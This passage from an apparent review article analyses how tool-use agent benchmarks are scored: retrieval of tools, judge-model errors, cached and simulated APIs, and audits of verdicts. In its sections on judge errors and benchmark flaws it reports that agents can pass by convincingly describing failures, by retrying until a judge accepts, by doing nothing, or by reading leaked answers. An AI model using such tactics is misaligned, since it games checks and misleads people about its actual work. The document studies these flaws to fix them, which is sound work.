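| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The 100% in the top row doesn't measure skill, because Claude had only one option. The rise from 87.1% to 93.1% with shorter lists is also hard to interpret, because the two figures cover different requests. The shorter lists often left out the right function on harder requests, which excluded those requests from the "chosen when shown" figure. On the 23 requests where the right function ranked second to fifth, Claude chose it 14 times from the list of five and about 11 times from the shorter lists.

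Repantis and colleagues call the last column "end-to-end" accuracy, but it covers only the choice of function. They didn't check whether Claude entered the right arguments or whether the call worked.

### Why retrieval seemed to help ToolLLaMA

Qin and colleagues found that the pass rate of their agent, ToolLLaMA, did not fall when a retriever chose its tools. Using tree search (DFSDT), ToolLLaMA passed 66.7% of requests with the supplied APIs and 67.3% with the five APIs that the retriever ranked highest out of more than 16,000.

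The difference is only eight passes. The test set has 200 requests in each group except I3-Inst., which has 100, so the scores correspond to 734 passes with supplied APIs and 742 with retrieved ones. But even a tie would be surprising, because a retriever can miss tools that the supplied set includes.

The team's explanation is that the retriever found better substitutes for many of the supplied APIs. This is plausible because the supplied APIs were the ones the team happened to sample when building the requests, and nobody checked whether the collection held better ones. In the birthday-party example that ChatGPT was meant to imitate, none of the listed APIs covered hotels, but a retriever could have found one that did. It could also replace a broken API with a working one. ToolLLaMA's win rate rose too, from 60.0% to 63.1%, although that score depends partly on the pass labels.

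The retriever's results make this explanation less likely. Its top five APIs closely matched the labels, scoring 0.85 out of 1 on NDCG, a ranking measure explained below. Most of the APIs it found were therefore probably already in the supplied set. Substitutes could still have filled the remaining places, since a request with two labelled APIs leaves three of the five open.

The rival explanation is that bad searches led to passes because the judge found the requests unsolvable with the retrieved APIs, as happened when Du and colleagues picked APIs at random. The rule that excuses an agent for giving up once it has tried every API could also have favoured retrieval, since an agent can try five APIs sooner than fifteen.

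### The AnyTool results

Du and colleagues reran the comparison on the 632 ToolBench requests left after their manual review. They used their stricter pass rate, which counts only solved requests. The table gives the average over the six groups.

| Agent | How it got its tools | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA, tree search | Retriever using OpenAI's general text embeddings | 8.5% |
| ToolLLaMA, tree search | Qin and colleagues' retriever | 22.9% |
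| ToolLLaMA, tree search | Supplied | 25.6% |
| GPT-3.5, single sequence | Supplied | 28.3% |
| GPT-3.5, tree search | Supplied | 33.5% |
| GPT-4, single sequence | Supplied | 29.6% |
| GPT-4, tree search | Retrieval feature of the AutoGen software | 13.1% |
| GPT-4, tree search | GPT-4 read the names of all APIs in batches | 15.2% |
| GPT-4, tree search | Qin and colleagues' retriever | 31.8% |
| GPT-4, tree search | Supplied | 38.9% |
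| AnyTool (GPT-4, tree search, repeated attempts) | Its own search | 58.2% |

With the same retriever as before, ToolLLaMA now scores slightly lower than with supplied APIs, and GPT-4 scores 7.1 points lower. The source of the tools can matter more than the model, since GPT-4 with either weak search method scores below ToolLLaMA with the trained retriever.

These results fit the rival explanation, since the advantage of retrieval disappeared once unsolvable requests stopped counting as passes. But they also give some evidence that substitutes helped. On I1-Inst., GPT-4 solved 42.6% of requests with retrieved APIs and 36.5% with supplied ones. A lenient rule for unsolvable requests can't explain that gain, because this pass rate doesn't use one. On I3-Inst., where requests span several tools, GPT-4 solved only one of 38 requests with retrieved APIs, compared with seven with supplied ones.

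The comparison can't show which explanation of the original result is right. Du and colleagues removed 468 of the 1,100 requests, including any that lacked essential details, contained fake values such as non-existent web addresses, or named a specific API. If retrieval had gained most of its passes on those requests, its advantage would disappear whether the passes came from real substitutes or from refusals. The judge and the pass rule had also changed, and some of the live services may have changed.

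They also ran ToolLLaMA with the retriever on all 1,100 requests, and it solved 20.4%, far below the 67.3% that Qin and colleagues reported for the same combination. Many of the original passes therefore probably weren't solutions by the stricter standard. But there is no matching run with supplied APIs, and that score would probably have been much lower under the stricter standard too.

The table also shows that AnyTool, which searched the whole collection, beat every agent that had the tools supplied. One reason may be that Du and colleagues kept requests that the full collection could serve, even if the supplied APIs couldn't.

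AnyTool also got more attempts at each request. After each attempt, GPT-4 judged whether the request was solved, and if it wasn't, AnyTool searched for more APIs and tried again. It did this 4.6 times per request on average and used about 135,000 tokens. Without the repeated attempts, its pass rate on I2-Inst. fell from 58.9% to 19.6%, well below GPT-4's 38.3% with supplied APIs. GPT-4 also assigned the final scores, so AnyTool could keep trying until its answer passed a check much like the final one.

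### How 56 solved tasks become a pass rate of 71%

A made-up example shows how the original rule can hide a drop in performance when the agent has to search for tools. Suppose an agent faces 100 solvable tasks and solves 70 with the labelled tools. A retriever then finds the right tools for 80 of the tasks, and the agent solves 56 of those, which is again 70%. The retriever finds nothing useful for the other 20. The judge labels 15 of these unsolvable and marks the remaining five as failed.

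| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled tools supplied | 70 / 100 | 70% |
| Retrieval, original rule | (56 + 15) / 100 | 71% |
| Retrieval, solved tasks only | 56 / 100 | 56% |
| Retrieval, tasks where it found the tools | 56 / 80 | 70% |
| Retrieval, leaving out tasks declared unsolvable | 56 / 85 | 66% |

With retrieval, the agent solves 14 fewer tasks for the user, but its score under the original rule rises by one point. The 70% in the fourth row fairly measures how well the agent uses the right tools once it has them, but it doesn't measure the retriever's performance.

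A worse retriever would score even higher. If $f$ is the share of tasks for which the retriever finds the tools, and the other rates stay the same, the original rule reports

$$0.70f + 0.75(1 - f) = 0.75 - 0.05f$$

so the score rises as $f$ falls. A retriever that never found a useful tool would get 75%. This happens whenever the judge excuses a larger share of failed searches than the agent solves after successful ones.

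An agent could also reach 71% by using substitute tools. If the retriever missed the labelled tools for 20 tasks but found other tools that solved 15 of them, the agent would really have solved 71 tasks. A paper would have to report how many passes were solved tasks and how many were excused failures for readers to tell the two cases apart.

### The APIBench test

Qin and colleagues also tested ToolLLaMA on APIBench, where retrieval made a large difference. APIBench, from an earlier paper by Patil and colleagues, contains requests for machine-learning models from three online libraries. The agent must name the right model and write the code that loads it. A program compares the syntax tree of this code with the expected call.

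| Agent and source of the API | HuggingFace | TorchHub | TensorHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA, Qin and colleagues' retriever | 16.77% | 51.16% | 40.59% |
| ToolLLaMA, correct API supplied | 88.80% | 85.88% | 88.62% |
| Gorilla, keyword retriever | 15.71% | 50.00% | 41.90% |
| Gorilla, correct API supplied | 89.27% | 93.01% | 94.16% |

Gorilla is a model trained on APIBench's own data. The rows here are for the version trained with retrieved APIs in its prompts.

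On the HuggingFace part of APIBench, ToolLLaMA's accuracy fell by 72 points when it had to rely on retrieval. This is partly because the retriever was trained on ToolBench requests, which are often worded much like the documentation, and not on APIBench. APIBench, unlike ToolBench, also gives no credit for a refusal.

The supplied version is also much easier than the supplied setting in ToolBench, because the correct API is already in the prompt and the agent mainly has to copy it into the right format. A score of 88.80% therefore doesn't show that ToolLLaMA could choose a suitable model from the library.

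The low score with retrieval may understate ToolLLaMA's performance, though. Of its HuggingFace answers, 16.77% were correct and 10.60% named an API that doesn't exist. The remaining 73% or so presumably named a real API other than the expected one. Some of those may have done the job just as well, since many models in such a library perform the same task. Because ToolBench's original rule can leave a useless search unpenalized and APIBench's check can mark a useful one as a failure, retrieval's true effect on performance may lie between the two results.

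### What retrieval scores measure

Researchers often score the retriever separately, by comparing its results with the labelled tools. Let $T^*$ be the set of labelled tools and $R_K$ the $K$ tools that the retriever ranks highest. Recall is the share of labelled tools on the list, and completeness is 1 only if all of them are there:

$$\text{Recall@}K = \frac{|R_K \cap T^*|}{|T^*|}, \qquad \text{Completeness@}K = [\,T^* \subseteq R_K\,]$$

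NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) gives more credit for labelled tools near the top. In its usual form, with $g_i = 1$ if the tool at rank $i$ has the label and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{NDCG@}K = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where $Z$ is the value the sum would have if all the labelled tools came first.

Suppose an agent needs a flight tool and a hotel tool to plan a trip. One retriever ranks the flight tool first but leaves the hotel tool out of its top five. Another ranks the two tools fourth and fifth.

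| Retriever | Recall@5 | Completeness@5 | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight tool first, hotel tool missing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Both tools, ranked fourth and fifth | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

NDCG gives a higher score to the list that can't complete the task. Ranking order matters to a person who reads only the first few search results, but an agent usually receives the whole list.

A success rule that requires only one relevant tool is looser still. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) discusses a system with 58 tools, of which about four are relevant to a typical task. A random selection of 20 tools would include at least one relevant tool 83% of the time, but all four only about 1% of the time.

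*Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ToolRet, the largest of these tests, with 7,615 requests and 43,215 tools drawn from more than 30 existing datasets. Given only the request, the best method found all the labelled tools in its top ten for 34% of requests on average. Scores rose to as much as 49% when the retriever also received an instruction describing the kind of tool needed. But GPT-4o was given the labelled tools when it wrote those instructions, so they contain hints that a real user might not give.

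Shi, Wang and colleagues also replaced the supplied tools in ToolBench with retrieved ones. On single-tool requests, GPT-3.5's pass rate fell by 11.4 points to 50.6% with one widely used retriever. ToolLLaMA's result was the opposite, even though Shi, Wang and colleagues used ToolBench's official pass rate. But they describe that measure as checking whether the model successfully calls the target tools to complete a task, which doesn't match the original rules. Pass rates were higher with retrievers they trained on more than 200,000 tool searches, so better retrieval does help agents, even if retrieval scores and pass rates don't rise and fall together.

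### When most of the tools aren't enough

A task that needs several tools can fail because one is missing. TRAJECT-Bench, He and colleagues' benchmark of reference trajectories, shows that scores can fall sharply. The table gives Claude 4's results on indirectly worded requests, where an exact match again requires all the reference tools and no others.

| Tools available to Claude 4 | Reference tools retrieved | Exact match | Correct answers |
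|---|---|---|---|
| All tools from the request's domain | Not applicable | 44.5% | 51.7% |
| 20 retrieved from that domain | 57.8% | 2.8% | 24.1% |
| 20 retrieved from all domains | 47.5% | 1.4% | 16.4% |

The retriever found more than half of the reference tools within the domain, but Claude used exactly the right set in fewer than 3% of tasks. If each tool had an independent 57.8% chance of being on the list, the list would include all five tools for a five-tool task only about 6% of the time. Claude still answered far more tasks correctly than it matched exactly, perhaps because it already knew some of the answers or didn't need every reference tool.

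On directly worded requests, the same retriever found 94.5% of the reference tools within the domain. Claude's exact-match score was higher with 20 tools (90.6%) than with the whole domain (84.6%). So whether retrieval helps or hurts depends on how people phrase their requests, which may be another reason the retriever did so well on ToolBench.

The number of searches also affects the score. Claude 4, working step by step with ReAct, scored 3.1% on exact match for the indirect requests when the software searched for tools once at the start, and 47.2% when the software searched again before each step. The second score is slightly higher than the 46.3% Claude 4 got with all the tools from the domain. A poor first search does much less damage if the agent can learn from early results and search again.

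### Missing labels and valid substitutes

All of these retrieval scores treat the labelled tools as the only correct ones. If a collection has 20 interchangeable weather tools but only one is labelled, a retriever that returns ten of them at random has a 50% chance of including the labelled one. Its expected recall is therefore 50%, even though every list it returns would serve the user.

ToolRet is especially prone to this because it merges datasets. A request from one dataset has labels only for that dataset's tools, even if another dataset contributed a tool that does the same job. Shi, Wang and colleagues defend the labels by arguing that people usually pick the most suitable of several similar tools, and that tools that look alike often differ in important details. For example, a search tool with a language setting is better for finding news in Chinese than one without.

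That is a good reason to prefer one tool over another when someone has compared them, but the original datasets' creators couldn't have compared their tools with those in datasets they weren't using. In ToolBench, the label mostly records which APIs the team sampled before ChatGPT wrote the request. Qin and colleagues say their retriever could find better APIs than the labeled ones, but a retriever loses points when it does so.

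Testing retrieved tools on the task itself avoids this problem, as long as the evaluator accepts more than one sequence of calls. Babu and Iyer note that each of their tasks has one intended sequence, so their count of wrong calls may penalise valid alternatives. Their simulated tools also return an error if a call has no prepared result for that task.

### Adding tools for the same model

Many agents now connect to services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to language models. An agent may have access to hundreds of tools this way, so several recent tests vary the number of tools while keeping the model the same.

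In *HumanMCP* (2026), GPT-4o mini picked the right tool 98.2% of the time from a list of 10, 92.4% from a list of 50 and 88.2% from a list of 100. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy fell by about the same amount. *ToolDreamer* (2025) found that GPT-4.1's performance stayed roughly steady between 10 and 128 tools, the most its provider allowed. The added tools in that test were random, so most were probably easy to rule out. The models and tasks also differed between the two papers, so the kind of tool added may not fully explain the difference in results.

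*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most controlled of these tests. It compares gateways, programs that sit between an agent and its MCP services. Some gateways show the agent every tool at once, while others let it search for tools. The benchmark keeps the tasks the same while adding up to 1,500 irrelevant tools from a pool of 11,118 real ones, and it checks the final state of the environment.

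As the number of tools grew, success fell slightly when models were given the full list but stayed about the same when they searched for tools. GPT-5.1 did better overall with the full list, even with many irrelevant tools, but GPT-5.4 did better with search once there were many. A weaker model may therefore do worse when it has to search than when it has to read a long list. Search also used far fewer tokens with a large collection, while the full list was faster with a small one.

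These results probably understate how confusing a large collection of tools can be. Zheng and colleagues removed any added tool that overlapped with the subject of the task, because the added tools were dummies that only returned errors. In real use, an agent may have to choose between two working calendar tools that belong to different accounts.

A shorter list helps only if it contains the right tools. In Babu and Iyer's tests, the four models completed 83% of tasks when shown all 100 tools, 72% when shown the ten best keyword matches, and 61% when shown the best five. Many tasks started with a search for an email or a calendar event, and keyword matching could favour tools needed later or not at all. *MCPVerse* (2025), which compares a supplied set with two larger ones, reports that some agents benefited from more tools. Extra tools can give an agent another way to do a task when the expected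 way is awkward or fails.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

To measure how searching for tools affects an agent's scores, researchers should change only how the agent gets the tools. The tasks must stay the same and be solvable both with the supplied tools and with the full collection. Otherwise, the agent may score higher when it searches only because the supplied set lacks a necessary tool.

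The tool pool also has to stay the same. When Du and colleagues gave AnyTool a random 1,000 APIs to search instead of more than 16,000, its pass rate on I2-Inst. fell from 58.9% to 18.6%, presumably because many of the necessary APIs were gone. Adding irrelevant tools also changes the size of the pool but doesn't remove any solutions, so it measures something different.

The number of tools shown to the agent affects the pass rate even when the pool doesn't change. Raising AnyTool's limit from 16 candidate APIs to 64 increased its pass rate on I3-Inst. from 42.1% to 63.2%. A comparison between retrievers should therefore give each the same limit or report results at several limits.

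When comparing retrievers, agents should also have the same search budget, including repeated attempts and any feedback from a judge. Otherwise, a difference in scores may come from extra searches rather than a better retriever. The agent supplied with tools should get the same number of attempts, because some of the gain from searching again may come from trying again.

The evaluator should accept valid substitutes in both settings and decide which tasks are solvable before checking what the retriever found. The denominator should then include every solvable task, even those for which the search failed. ToolLLaMA's pass rates of 67.3% and 66.7% can't show whether retrieval helped, because we don't know how many passes in each setting were solved requests.

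## Errors in judges, checkers and test environments

A benchmark score can be wrong even when everyone follows the scoring rules. The evaluator may misjudge an attempt. The label it relies on, such as a reference answer or a target database state, may be wrong. The test environment may also fail, for instance because an API has shut down since the benchmark came out.

### How wrong verdicts change a score

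An evaluator can fail an attempt that succeeded (a false failure) or pass one that didn't (a false pass). Let $t$ be the share of tasks the agent really completes. Let $s$, the sensitivity, be the share of successful attempts that the evaluator passes, and let $f$, the false-pass rate, be the share of unsuccessful attempts that it passes. The observed score is

$$\text{observed rate} = t\,s + (1 - t)\,f$$

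Suppose an evaluator passes 90% of successful attempts and 20% of unsuccessful ones.

| | Tasks really completed | Calculation | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 | 83% |
| Agent B | 60% | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 | 62% |
| Agent C | 20% | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 | 34% |

Although 14% of the verdicts on B are wrong, its score is only two points off because the false passes nearly cancel the false failures. With these error rates, agents that complete fewer than two thirds of the tasks score too high, and stronger agents score too low. All gaps between agents are multiplied by $s - f$, here 0.7, so the 30 points between A and B become 21. An agent that completed every task would score 90%, and one that completed none would score 20%.

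The ranking stays correct as long as $s$ and $f$ are the same for every agent, but they may differ between agents. Suppose agent D completes 50% of the tasks but describes its failures so convincingly that the evaluator passes half of them. Its score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%, which puts it ahead of B.

If the error rates are known, the formula can be turned around to estimate the true rate:

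$$t = \frac{\text{observed rate} - f}{s - f}$$

This requires people to check a sample of both successful and unsuccessful attempts, ideally for each agent. Most papers report only how often the judge agreed with people overall, which isn't enough to work out $s$ and $f$.

### How often judge models agree with people

Qin and colleagues compared ToolBench's ChatGPT judge with human annotators, using 300 test requests for each method they sampled. The judge agreed with the annotators on 87.1% of pass labels for ChatGPT, ToolLLaMA and GPT-4, all with tree search. It agreed on 80.3% of comparisons between two attempts, one by ChatGPT with ReAct and the other by ChatGPT with tree search.

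Guo and colleagues got much lower figures when three annotators checked judgments from their own experiments.

| Judge | Does the answer solve the request? (50 cases) | Which attempt is better? (50 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68% right | 56% right |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% right | 78% right |

These samples are small. GPT-4 Turbo was right on 37 of the 50 answers and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 34. With 50 cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo's measured accuracy of 68% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 54% to 79%. The evidence that GPT-4 Turbo is the better judge is stronger for comparisons, where it was right 39 times and GPT-3.5 Turbo 28 times. The models that Guo and colleagues used to decide which requests were solvable were 71% to 82% accurate on 100 cases.

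The gap between 87.1% and 68% may arise partly because the attempts came from different experiments and because a ToolBench pass label depends on more than whether the answer solves the request. High raw agreement is also easier to reach when most attempts get the same label. The three methods in Qin and colleagues' check had an average pass rate of about 68% in the main results. If the annotators passed a similar share, a judge that passed every attempt would have agreed with them about two thirds of the time.

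People are not a perfect standard either. Qin and colleagues don't report how often their experts disagreed about which of two paths was better, so it is unclear how much the 80.3% agreement could improve.

Du and colleagues report the highest agreement, 96.5% for GPT-4, compared with 73.9% for GPT-3.5. They used answers from their own agent, AnyTool, to single-tool requests in the I1-Inst group. The percentages are consistent with 111 agreements for GPT-4 and 85 for GPT-3.5 on the 115 requests left in that group after their manual review. The result may not hold for longer tasks or other agents' answers.

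Agreement with human labels also can't reveal mistakes that the judge and the annotators share. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, trained the judge behind StableToolBench's final-answer correctness score, which matched human labels with 88.3% accuracy on a sample of 77 answers. But the judge isn't given the agent's tool calls, so neither it nor a person with the same information could tell a temperature that an API returned from one that the agent made up.

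### Retrying until the judge is satisfied

AnyTool makes judge errors harder to interpret because GPT-4 both decides whether the agent should try again and assigns the final score.

Suppose an agent never solves a task, but the judge accepts one wrong answer in ten. With one attempt per task, the agent scores 10%. If it can make up to five attempts and stops when the judge accepts one, the chance that the judge accepts a wrong answer along the way is

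$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

The effect on the final score depends on whether the judge's errors are random or consistent. If they are random, the final check is independent of the earlier ones and rejects nine out of ten wrong answers, including those the judge accepted earlier, so the score stays at 10%. But if the judge always accepts, for example, a confident statement that a booking went through, it will accept that statement again in the final check, and the agent will score 41% without completing any task.

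Real errors are probably a mix of both. Using the same model for both checks makes repeated errors more likely. Each retry also gives the agent another chance to produce an answer that the judge wrongly accepts.

Du and colleagues' human check is somewhat reassuring because it used AnyTool's own answers. If it covered 115 of them, GPT-4 and the human evaluators disagreed on only four. Even if all four were false passes, they would have added at most 3.5 points to AnyTool's 52.2% pass rate in that group. Retrying raised the pass rate in other groups by far more than that, so much of the gain probably came from real solutions. A final check by people or an unrelated model would be better evidence if it covered the multi-tool groups, where AnyTool gained most.

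### APIs that stopped working

In early 2024, Guo and colleagues tested the APIs that ToolBench had collected the year before. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the calls, and only 44.4% of them succeeded. Most of the others failed because the API was unavailable, and some because the benchmark's account lacked authorisation. Problems in ToolBench's stored documentation, which the team repaired, also caused some failures, so not all of the 55.6% of calls that failed were to services that had shut down.

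Guo and colleagues reran four combinations of model and method on I1-Inst, and all four had lower pass rates than Qin and colleagues had published. To isolate the effect of broken APIs, they disabled random samples of the tools that still worked. The solvable pass rate fell considerably as they disabled more. An agent tested in 2024 could therefore score lower than one tested in 2023 just because it had fewer working tools.

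StableToolBench replaces direct access to the APIs with a server that handles each call in up to three steps:

1. It looks for a stored response to the same call, with the same API and arguments.
2. If there is none, it calls the real API.
3. If the real API fails, GPT-4 Turbo simulates a response from the documentation and up to five real examples.

The server caches each new response, so the next agent to make the same call gets the same result. By February 2024, the cache held 164,980 responses. With the server in place, disabling half of the working tools did not significantly change scores.

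The cache works best for agents that behave like earlier ones. When Guo and colleagues reran agents whose previous calls were already in the cache, it covered about 97% of their calls. For newer models, it covered between 75.8% and 91.4%. An earlier version of the cache, with 91.6% of the entries, covered about 35% of calls for either set of agents. Much of the coverage therefore came from the most recent entries, and an agent with a very different approach would probably depend more on simulated responses.

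### What simulated APIs leave out

Guo and colleagues tested the simulator's realism with 70 working APIs. Three annotators compared real and simulated responses to the same call and chose the one that seemed more like a real API's. They often called it a tie, but otherwise picked the simulated response more often. In a separate check of 50 simulated responses, a person judged that 90% reasonably followed the documentation.

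Both checks measure whether a response is plausible rather than true, and Guo and colleagues accept this. If an agent asks for today's weather, the simulator only has to return a reasonable temperature. That is enough to test whether the agent calls the right API and reports the result accurately, but not whether the user gets correct information.

In *SEAL*, Kim, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2024) went further and replaced all API responses with simulated ones, which they stored for reuse. They acknowledge that the model simulating them may invent information, but consider repeatable responses more important for a benchmark.

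The choice of simulator can also affect scores. Guo and colleagues changed only the version and randomness setting of the GPT-4 Turbo model that simulated the APIs, and the average score for GPT-4 Turbo with tree search ranged from 73.2% to 77.3%. They consider this within normal variation, but a four-point difference could change a close ranking.

The follow-up project, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, trained a simulator instead of prompting a general model. The team collected about 95,000 requests and responses, some of them synthetic, for more than 7,000 APIs on RapidAPI, and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on them. They compared its output with real responses using BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. On successful calls to APIs in the training data, MirrorAPI scored between 74 and 86 out of 100, while GPT-4o scored between 10 and 15. On successful calls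 to new APIs, MirrorAPI scored 35.6 and GPT-4o scored 13.4. Much of MirrorAPI's accuracy therefore seems to come from training on responses from the same APIs.

A more important test is whether agents get the same scores with simulated APIs as with real ones. The team wrote new requests, kept 158 for which the real APIs worked, and ran three models on them. Scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real APIs, but scores with GPT-4o as the simulator were much lower. The annotators in the earlier realism test had seen responses from GPT-4 Turbo, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show why it isn't enough to check that a simulator's responses look realistic.

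MirrorAPI doesn't simulate connection failures, and the 158 requests excluded broken APIs, so neither tests how an agent copes with an outage. This may explain why tree search lost its advantage; the team suggests that retrying helps less when fewer APIs fail. In the original StableToolBench results, tree search raised ToolLLaMA's average from 33.9% to 46.6%. In the version with a MirrorAPI simulator, the averages were 22.8% and 22.9%. The judge had also changed from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, which may account for some of the overall drop.

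Stored responses create another problem for tools that change something. Suppose an agent lists a user's reminders, adds one, and lists them again to check. The second list request is identical to the first, so a cache that matches requests only by API and arguments returns the old list. The agent may conclude that its change failed and add the reminder again. A real database, such as the ones behind API-Bank's tools, avoids this.

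### An audit of 496 verdicts

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) checked official verdicts on four tool-use benchmarks in July 2026. Three experts reviewed the record of each attempt and decided whether the agent had achieved the user's goal. Two of the benchmarks, tau2-bench (the successor to tau-bench) and BFCL v4, score mainly with programs. The other two, MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench, use judge models to score agents that work with large collections of MCP tools.

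| Benchmark | Agent's model | Tasks | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench Retail | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | MiniMax M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | MiniMax M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | MiniMax M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| Total | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

Fixed programs were not always more accurate than judge models, since BFCL, which uses a program, had a higher rate of disagreement than MCP-Atlas, which uses a judge model. In one set of 50 multi-turn BFCL tasks, the program marked 25 attempts as failed, 20 of them because the final state didn't match the expected one. Some of those 20 attempts left out a required action, while others produced a state that differed only in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't say how many of the 20 belong to each group.

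On tau2-bench, the experts disputed 9.8% of the verdicts, eight as false failures and three as false passes. These errors partly cancelled out, so the benchmark understated the agent's score by five tasks, or 4.5 points.

In one of the false failures, a user wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. It also made all five expected calls and left the database in the right state. The attempt failed because the evaluator required the text "1628" in the reply, a total that included the flights the user was cancelling. The evaluator's code worked as designed, but the expected answer it was given was wrong.

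In one reported false pass, a user asked an agent to return two orders. The agent transferred the user to a human without making the returns. The attempt passed because the database was unchanged, which matched the evaluator's expected result.

The second case is less clear because Vaghasiya and colleagues don't explain why the reference solution left the database unchanged. If the shop's policy ruled out the returns, a transfer may have been the right response. Their experts judged whether the user's goal was met, while tau2-bench also tests whether the agent follows company policy, so some disagreements may come from different standards rather than evaluator errors.

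The audit has other limits. It used one model per benchmark, and an evaluator's error rate can vary with the agent it judges, so the table doesn't show that LiveMCPBench's evaluator is three times as unreliable as tau2-bench's. The flight example appears under tau2-bench Retail, although the retail tasks are about shop orders, which raises doubts about how the team sorted its cases. The review took 89 hours of annotators' time, or about 11 minutes per task. If all three experts read every record, each spent less than four minutes per record on average.

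The team also offers its own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, so it has an interest in finding faults in others. The team reports that Tool-Veritas's verdicts matched those of experts on 95.5% of 420 attempts, and that all 19 mismatches were attempts that Tool-Veritas failed and the experts passed. As the team notes, the tasks and models differed from those in the audit, so the comparison doesn't prove that its evaluator is better.

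Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same model on the same 95 LiveMCPBench tasks 23 times to see how stable the scores are. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

Part of this variation comes from the evaluator. In each run, a judge model writes a new list of key points for every task, then decides whether the attempt satisfies them. The same attempt could therefore be judged against a stricter list in one run than in another. The software's default judge, GPT-4.1 mini, is also weaker than the one recommended in the benchmark's paper. But the agent also made new attempts in each run, so the audit can't separate the two sources of variation. Separating them would require scoring the same attempts repeatedly.

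The variation is large. If every task had an independent 69.4% chance of passing in each run, the standard deviation of the pass rate would be about 4.7 points. On real tasks, the pass rate should vary less than that, because some tasks are easy enough to pass every time and others are nearly impossible. Either many individual verdicts were close to chance, or something affected whole runs at once, such as a tool outage.

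### Looking for flaws before publishing a score

Many of these problems can be found before anyone compares agents. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for this purpose. The checklist mainly requires task validity, meaning that an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to test, and outcome validity, meaning that the evaluator passes an attempt only if the agent completed the task. It also covers how the benchmark reports its results.

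Several items on the checklist apply directly to tool use. Benchmark makers should check that APIs are available, stop the test if one goes down, and reset the environment between tasks. If a program grades the agent by comparing states, it should accept every state that a successful agent could produce and check for unwanted changes elsewhere. If a model acts as judge, the makers should publish evidence of its accuracy, its consistency and its agreement with people.

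Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. One example is tau-bench's airline tasks, some of which are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it. The right response is to look up the rules and refuse. But an agent that returned nothing also left the database in the expected state, and it passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

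Running a do-nothing agent is therefore an easy test for false passes. The checklist also recommends a program that solves each task automatically, which can reveal false failures, where a correct solution is marked wrong. But this second test misses errors that affect the solution and the check in the same way. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tasks in which agents must apply written rules, traces errors shared by the process that generated the reference answers and the process that replayed them. If a program misreads a refund rule both when it creates the answer and when it checks it, the two will match and the mistake will stay hidden.

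Reading the records of real attempts can expose flaws that a review of the code misses, but these records are often too long for people to read many of them. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested whether language models could read them first. They wrote prompts, which they call scanners, for four kinds of flaw and ran each with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Human graders then reviewed a sample of the records. In the table, sensitivity is the share of flawed records the scanner flagged, and specificity is the share of sound records it did not flag.

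| Flaw | GPT-5.4: sensitivity / specificity | Claude Sonnet 4.6: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could see the answer | 70% / 84% | 42% / 95% |
| A tool or the environment failed | 74% / 89% | 17% / 92% |
| The agent could guess the answer | 93% / 86% | 44% / 94% |
| The required answer format was unclear | 25% / 97% | 45% / 89% |

The scanners found that in CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, some agents could read the answer in the code for a plot without running the analysis. They also showed that in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, some agents found the human programmers' fix in the project's version history.

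The scanners also raised many false alarms. GPT-5.4's published scores imply that only about one in six of its tool-failure flags was correct. Tool failures were rare in the sample, so even a small error rate on records without them produced more false flags than true ones. Mohl and colleagues suggest that the scanner lacked context about how each benchmark was meant to work. In CORE-Bench, for example, setting up missing software is part of the task.

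Even these figures may somewhat overstate the scanners' performance, because the graders could see the scanners' output when they reviewed the test records. The test records included 328 from tau2-bench, but none of the four scanners was designed to look for wrong reference answers, so they could have missed the $1,628 error even if they had worked perfectly.

The study also gives a rule for how many records to check. Suppose a flaw affects 5% of records and a human grader notices it 80% of the time. The chance of finding no examples in 75 records is

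$$(1 - 0.05 \times 0.8)^{75} \approx 4.7\%$$

If people check 75 randomly chosen records and find no instance of a flaw, they can be fairly confident that it affects fewer than 5% of records. A scanner that catches only half the cases would need about 120 records for the same confidence. Finding none in ten records would be weak evidence that the flaw is rare.

### Corrected versions

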